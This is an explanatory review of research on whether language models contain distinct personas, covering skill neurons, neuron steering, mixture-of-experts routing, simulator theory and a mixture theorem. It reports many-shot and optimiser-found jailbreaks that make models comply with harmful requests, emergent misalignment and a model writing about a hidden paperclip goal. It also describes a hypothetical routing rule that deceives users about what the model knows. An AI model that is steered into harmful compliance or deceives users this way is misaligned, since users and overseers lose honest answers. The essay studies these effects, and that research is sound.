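Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the result in RoBERTa and also found skill neurons in T5. They then tested both models on texts altered to mislead a classifier. On one task, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 45.1%, and its skill neurons were no longer among the most predictive. T5's skill neurons mostly remained among the most predictive, and its accuracy on the same task fell only to 60.1%.

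Each task had its own texts, as in Han and colleagues' tests of task-specific neurons, so these experiments don't show that the soft prompt selects the neurons. Since a skill neuron's activation predicts the answer, the neuron may also only pass on an answer that other neurons computed. Adding noise to it would make the model less accurate in that case too. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. This is also a narrow skill that any persona needs.

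### Pushing one neuron at a time

*What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, a 2026 website from Neuron Persona Library, reports how the model answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down. Without a push, the model replies that it is Qwen, a language model made by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies with a push (3.9%), it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up.

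A push adds the neuron's output vector w_n to the residual stream after layer L:

h_L ← h_L ± α · r_L · w_n / ‖w_n‖

Here r_L is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and α starts at 1.25, so the added vector is at first longer than the stream. If the reply made no sense, the researchers tried again with smaller values of α, down to 0.5. This is a steering experiment with 442,368 ready-made vectors, and it provides little evidence about what a neuron does at its normal strength.

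The library is useful for finding candidates, but everything in it is based on a single question. About a third of replies under strong pushes change when only the grouping of the computations changes, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in repeated runs. A language model assigned all the labels, and no person has checked them. The library also lacks a comparison with random vectors of the same length, some of which might also make Qwen claim to be a virus.

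The identity a model claims is only one part of a persona, so researchers should also ask the smallpox virus persona about other topics, such as hospitals or vaccines. Silencing neuron 271 while prompting the model to play the same character would show whether that neuron is necessary for the role.

### What one neuron contributes

A neuron can hardly belong to one persona if it has several unrelated functions. Researchers have long known that a single neuron may fire on very different inputs, so many stopped studying neurons individually. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, published by Anthropic, November 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

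One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output toward the name "John" both when the subject is the writer of the fourth Gospel and when it is the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron has one effect on the output, even though the inputs that activate it mix religion with hacking. It is a poor candidate for a neuron that only one persona uses, because a priest and a hacker would both need it. A network can therefore be made of neurons with clear functions and still use the same neurons for every persona.

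Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. A persona involves much more than one fact, so it is probably spread across at least as many neurons. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, to those of the original models and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

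*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, found that most neurons do little at any given moment. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some had several. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

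Both studies chose the strongest neurons separately for each token. A model could use a small share of its neurons for each token but, over a whole reply, use the same set of neurons for a pirate persona as for a librarian persona.

### Models that send tokens to different weights

Mixture-of-experts models do send different tokens through different weights. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores several small MLPs, called experts, for every token, and only the highest-scoring few run:

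y = Σ_i g_i E_i(h)

E_i is the output of expert i, and g_i is the weight on that output, which is zero unless the router picks expert i. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router picks the two with the highest scores. In a common version, a softmax over all four scores gives the first two experts weights of 0.64 and 0.24, and the other two don't run. If a persona prompt changed the residual stream enough to raise the third score from 0 to 1.5, the token would go to experts 1 and 3 instead.

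Mixtral-8x7B uses a quarter of its experts for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 6%. The attention weights are the same for every token, so two personas could at most use separate MLPs. The router's input contains information about both the query and the context, so the context alone doesn't determine which experts are used. A persona could still have its own experts if the router consistently sent the same words to different experts under its prompt than under another persona's prompt.

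### What experts specialise in

According to *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, routing a whole input at once tends to group experts by topic, while routing token by token gives finer specialisation. Today's language models mostly route by token. Their training usually includes a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, which makes an expert less likely to specialise in a single subject.

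Researchers disagree about what experts in these models do. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, conclude that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. For each of hundreds of experts, they collected passages where the expert had a large effect on the output, had a language model describe what the passages had in common, and tested the description on new text. They argue against both the studies that found experts for broad fields such as biology or code and those that found that routing mostly follows individual words and grammar.

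They also found that neurons inside experts mix fewer concepts than neurons in ordinary MLPs. The test somewhat favoured the experts, since each was tested only on tokens that the router had sent to it. But the difference grew as models used a smaller share of their experts per token, which suggests that routing itself contributes to the difference.

There is less evidence that whole subjects have their own experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) compared the experts that each of three models used in different domains. The average overlap was about 0.87 in each model, so two groups of equal size would share 93% of their experts. The paper calls these recurring experts a "standing committee". This is compatible with experts specializing in narrow operations, because text on almost any subject needs brackets, verbs and lists.

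Language is the best example so far of a whole-text property that affects routing. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how much weight each expert received on Hebrew and on English. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts received measurably more weight on one language than on the other, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. But Hebrew and English texts consist of different tokens, so a router that depended only on the current token could produce this result. Two personas speaking English use mostly the same tokens, so a router would need a subtler signal to distinguish them.

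The closest evidence on personas concerns users' preferences. In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) fine-tuned three models to follow system messages about matters such as style and the reader's background knowledge. They trained the routers first, then the experts that the routers used most. They then trained a crosscoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder but covers two models at once, to find latents that belonged mainly to the fine-tuned version. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 157 of 65,536 latents did, including one that tracked how expert the audience was.

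For each latent, Islam and colleagues listed the experts that the router chose more often when the latent was active. Different latents had different small groups of experts, and boosting those experts in the original model moved its behaviour towards that of the fine-tuned one. Some of this separation comes from the method, because the researchers chose the settings that made the groups as distinct and stable as possible. They had also trained the routers and experts for this purpose, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary pretraining assigns experts to preferences.

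In Qwen, 82% of the latents responded mainly to the system message, as did 85% in OLMoE, although one would expect a persona to be active in the reply. Only in Mixtral did a large minority, 41%, respond mainly to the reply. Many of these experts may therefore specialise in processing a request for a certain style, while the experts that the model always uses generate the reply.

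## The argument that a language model contains a repertoire of characters

The idea that a language model contains characters began as an argument about what predicting text requires, before researchers had looked for personas in activations or weights. The argument has four steps:

1. People with different goals, beliefs and styles wrote the pretraining text, so a network predicts it better if it models those people.
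2. Given a context, the network infers what kind of author or character is speaking and continues the text accordingly.
3. Post-training narrows this inference to one character, the Assistant.
4. The best way to predict what an AI assistant will do is therefore to ask which character is in force.

### From simulators to the Assistant

In the 2010s, writers on AI safety debated whether the safest AI would be an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, GPT fitted none of these types. In *Simulators* (2022), Janus called GPT a simulator and the people and things in its text simulacra. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern rocks and people with opposite plans but have no goals of their own. The claim applies only as far as the trained network does what its training objective rewards.

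Comparing a language model to the laws of physics doesn't imply that the model stores characters, since any particular rock comes from the initial state and not from the laws. A language model does hold a lot of information about particular people, so a name in a prompt can introduce details that the prompt doesn't state. But a model that applied one general rule to different starting points would also count as a simulator.

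Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, made the more limited claim that a model can infer and represent properties of an agent likely to have produced the context, such as beliefs and goals, even though it is trained only on text and has no access to the writers' mental states. He argued that these representations then influence what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence speech. He surveyed evidence for this in models he described as error-prone. Representing a few such properties is closer to placing an agent along a few dimensions than to selecting a character from a list.

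Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role, which lets people say it "wants" or "believes" something without attributing human desires to the network. They also argued that the model doesn't commit to one character. Suppose a chatbot claims to have thought of an object in a game of twenty questions. If the user gives up and regenerates the chatbot's final reply several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. Those answers rule out some objects but leave several possible, and a conversation can leave several characters possible in the same way.

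Marks and colleagues named the persona selection model in 2026, but they don't claim the underlying idea is new. In their formal statement, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, and each post-training example is evidence about the Assistant. If an example pairs input x with output y, training raises the weight of every hypothesis on which the Assistant would answer x with y, and lowers the weight of the others. Post-training still leaves a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. On this account, many-shot jailbreaks work because a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with them.

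### How well each step holds

The first step of the argument is right that training rewards modelling people. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A model can't continue the story well without keeping track of what each of them knows and wants. The example doesn't show how detailed this modelling is or whether the network keeps a separate model of each person. Many sources of text also aren't people. A commenter on *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* first proposed counting every distinct process that generates text as a persona, including Wikipedia's style, then withdrew the word for sources such as automated weather stations. A reply added that the link between "what kind of document is this?" and a model's goals and values still needs working out.

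For the second step, results from small networks support the theory that a prompt acts as evidence about its source, as an earlier section explained. Marks and colleagues describe a case in a larger model, from Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had never been trained on examples of Pangolin doing so. The name therefore selected an ability from the weights. However, the training had deliberately linked the name to German, and responding in German is a single habit rather than a whole character.

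The best evidence for the third step is that training a model on one habit can also give it others that go with that habit. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for instance, that the United States has 38 states. They trained another to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it behaved like the evil Terminator of that film. A list of bird names doesn't contain the number of states, so the association must come from pretraining.

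But these results came before the theory was formally stated, and a commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. For example, most people who write insecure code are careless, so if training on insecure code had left the model benign instead of causing emergent misalignment, one could have said that the model had inferred a careless but well-meaning programmer. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples look deliberate. By his estimate, about a sixth of them insert, unprompted, a command that gives every user full access to a file. He added that the theory predicts only more malice than before training, which could happen even if most people who write insecure code aren't malicious. The commenter conceded that the result with bird names is harder to explain away.

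The reply explains the direction of the change, but the theory does little to predict its size. Insecure code should also raise the weight of incompetence and sarcasm, and the four-part statement doesn't determine which will dominate. The critic reasonably asks for surprising predictions made in advance.

The fourth step goes beyond the other three, because a model could represent many characters while something else drives much of its behaviour. It has some support, since assistants sometimes behave like characters in pretraining text in ways that their training as assistants gave them no obvious reason to learn. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, the standard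 goal of a dangerous AI in thought experiments.

Other behaviour doesn't resemble any character. Some models have produced the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, its reasoning was correct, but it answered no and then corrected itself. Odd strings of text found by an optimiser can also make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still trying to portray the Assistant but does it badly, like an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any behaviour that fits no character could count as a bad portrayal. The reply would be more convincing if the same model made the same mistakes when writing as other characters, since a gap in an author's knowledge should affect every character.

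### The mixture theorem

Wolf and colleagues (2023) turned the picture of competing characters into a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. A language model assigns a probability P(s) to every text s. They write this distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

Here α is the weight of the bad component. After a prompt c, the model's continuations are again a mixture, but with a new weight:

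α_c = α P₋(c) / [α P₋(c) + (1 − α) P₊(c)]

This is the earlier Bayesian formula with two sources, and it is easier to use as odds. The odds of the bad component after the prompt equal the odds before it multiplied by P₋(c)/P₊(c), which is how many times more probable the prompt is under the bad component than under the other.

Suppose a rude component has a weight of 1% and a polite one has 99%. The rude component answers a certain question with an insult 80% of the time, and the polite one 1% of the time. For simplicity, the prompt doesn't change these rates. Each sentence of the prompt is four times as probable under the rude component, so each one multiplies the odds in favor of that component by four.

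| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, rude to polite | Weight of the rude component | Chance of an insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 4 : 99 | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 64 : 99 | 39.3% | 32.0% |
| 5 | 1,024 : 99 | 91.2% | 73.0% |
| 7 | 16,384 : 99 | 99.4% | 79.5% |

Neither component has changed. The model's behaviour goes from almost always polite to mostly rude because the prompt has moved the weight between them.

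Wolf and colleagues prove that if the bad component has any weight α above zero, behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest, then some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as that component does alone. The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In the example, the rude component starts at one in a hundred and reaches even odds after between three and four sentences. If it started at one in a million, it would need ten. Training that makes a character rarer without removing it therefore offers limited protection against someone who can write a long prompt. Wolf and colleagues regard jailbreaks as a demonstration of this.

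### Why the decomposition shows nothing about mechanism

Any distribution can be written as a mixture. Pick any set of texts A that has some probability but not all of it, and then

P(s) = P(A) · P(s | A) + P(not A) · P(s | not A)

Let A be the set of texts that never use the letter "e". Every language model is then exactly a mixture of an author who never uses the letter and an author who uses it at least once. As the theorem requires, each further sentence without an "e" raises the weight of the first author, and a single "e" reduces it to zero. This does not show that the network contains an author who avoids "e", because the same split works for a program that only counts which words follow which.

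The same distribution can be divided into components in more than one way. A fair coin lands heads half the time, but so does an equal mixture of a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, or of an 80% coin and a 20% coin. If each coin drawn is flipped only once, no amount of data can distinguish these descriptions. Longer sequences of flips from the same coin can, because the mixtures make later flips depend on earlier ones. But even a mixture that fits long sequences perfectly describes only the output, and may not match the network's internal computation. The coin networks in an earlier section behaved like a mixture of infinitely many coins while tracking little more than two counts.

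The theorem's conditions are therefore its substantive part. A model that inserted an insult into 1% of its replies at random, regardless of the earlier text, would not meet them. Its texts could still be divided into those with insults and those without, but no prompt would change the rate. The theorem applies only if bad behaviour persists and can be predicted from earlier text, which can be tested by measuring how fast behaviour shifts as a prompt grows. If the conditions hold, the model's behaviour depends on context as a mixture of characters would, but whether the network stores those characters remains open.

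### A description or a part of the model

The most basic objection is that a character may be only a useful summary of behaviour. A meteorologist can track a storm, name it and predict its path, although the atmosphere has no separate component for it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* accepts that the concept of a persona may be imprecise, but argues that its research programme doesn't depend much on the concept's precision. It loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated propensities, which researchers can study without locating them in the weights.

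Marks and colleagues reply with evidence from inside models. Features that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human writing make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers add them to the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also usually work well on the post-trained one. So the network represents the Assistant with the same features it uses for other characters. This supports the view that talk of characters does more than describe the model's behavior, but shared features for traits don't show that the network stores a set of characters. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would overstate how much post-training reuses existing features.

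A related difficulty is that all the characters draw on the same knowledge and skills, just as the actor's two roles share one memory. To play a schoolchild convincingly, a model has to hold back chemistry that it would use as a professor. Knowing which character is in force helps to predict how a model will tend to use its abilities, but not what those abilities are, because they belong to the network. The failures at arithmetic above are an example of this limit. The definition in terms of propensities avoids the difficulty by leaving abilities out.

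Models may also differ in how many characters they contain. According to Center on Long-Term Risk, Janus has come to see large differences between models. In this view, Claude Opus 3 appears tightly coupled to one dominant, coherent persona, while Opus 4 is more like a "hive mind" of many. Some personas also seem to recur across model families. If models do differ in this way, "the Assistant" may name a single stable character in one model and many loosely related ones in another, and a theory that works for the first could predict the second badly. The persona selection model allows for this because it describes a distribution over Assistants, but a broad distribution gives weaker predictions.

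### Dispositions that no character had

Long post-training could also produce behaviour that doesn't come from any character. Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go without any human games. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that persona theory predicts some current results but calls it an incomplete model of AI behaviour, now and in future.

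A comment on the post from the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks would give a network a central "I" unlike any character in its training text. In pretraining, the network predicts text that others wrote, but in reinforcement learning it acts and then receives the results of its own actions. According to the comment, a system trained to reduce prediction error will develop some form of agency and a model of itself in such a loop. It could still play arbitrary characters, much as most people have one identity but can imitate others. The argument is theoretical, and the comment offers no experiment that separates a new central character from a heavily modified old one.

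Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect reuse instead. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and adapting an existing model of human agents is a simpler way to fit the training data than learning agency afresh. They compare this reuse to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. They acknowledge that the first reason is uncertain. One study found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows. They had not noticed the theory predicting behaviour less well after post-training expanded in 2025, but they had not measured this.

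The forelimb comparison also shows how the theory could stop being useful for prediction. A whale's flipper evolved from a leg, but nobody could predict how whales swim by studying how their ancestors walked. A reader commenting on the post expected heavy training to gradually distort the Assistant until it no longer resembled any persona from pretraining. One could still call the result a persona because of its origin, but the theory would lose its practical advantage, which is that one can predict the Assistant from what is known about people and fictional characters.

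### Agency outside the persona

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI assistant does, and they describe several possible sources of goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme is the "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster: the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask, which it could take off. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters inside. The network might also simulate another humanlike character who plays the part of the Assistant. Or it might be generating a story in which a helpful assistant later starts to behave badly, without the Assistant intending this.

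Another possibility, the router, is the most directly relevant to selection. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or to portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, since Bob doesn't know the answer. The user is still deceived because of the rule that chooses between the characters. That rule depends on the query, so it isn't a key in the sense used here, and studying Alice and Bob separately would not reveal it.

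Some behaviour does extend beyond the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads, or the task of writing a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, which simply predicting what users write would not explain. Its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

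This rules out the strictest operating-system view, but several other views can explain it. The network may have acquired its own preferences that match the Assistant's, it may have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into other voices. A hidden agent with stable goals would presumably show them even without the usual dialogue format, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, given a request for a poem about cats without that format, continued it as part of a programming notebook. Marks and colleagues conclude that such observations give little reason to prefer one view over another.

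Another reader suggested testing the Alice and Bob case more directly by training a probe on the activations of an Assistant that lies and checking whether the probe also detects deception by a router. Developers could build both versions, since fine-tuning readily produces models that change character when given a cue. The two would give the same answers about the Olympics, but the probe should detect deception only in the lying Alice.
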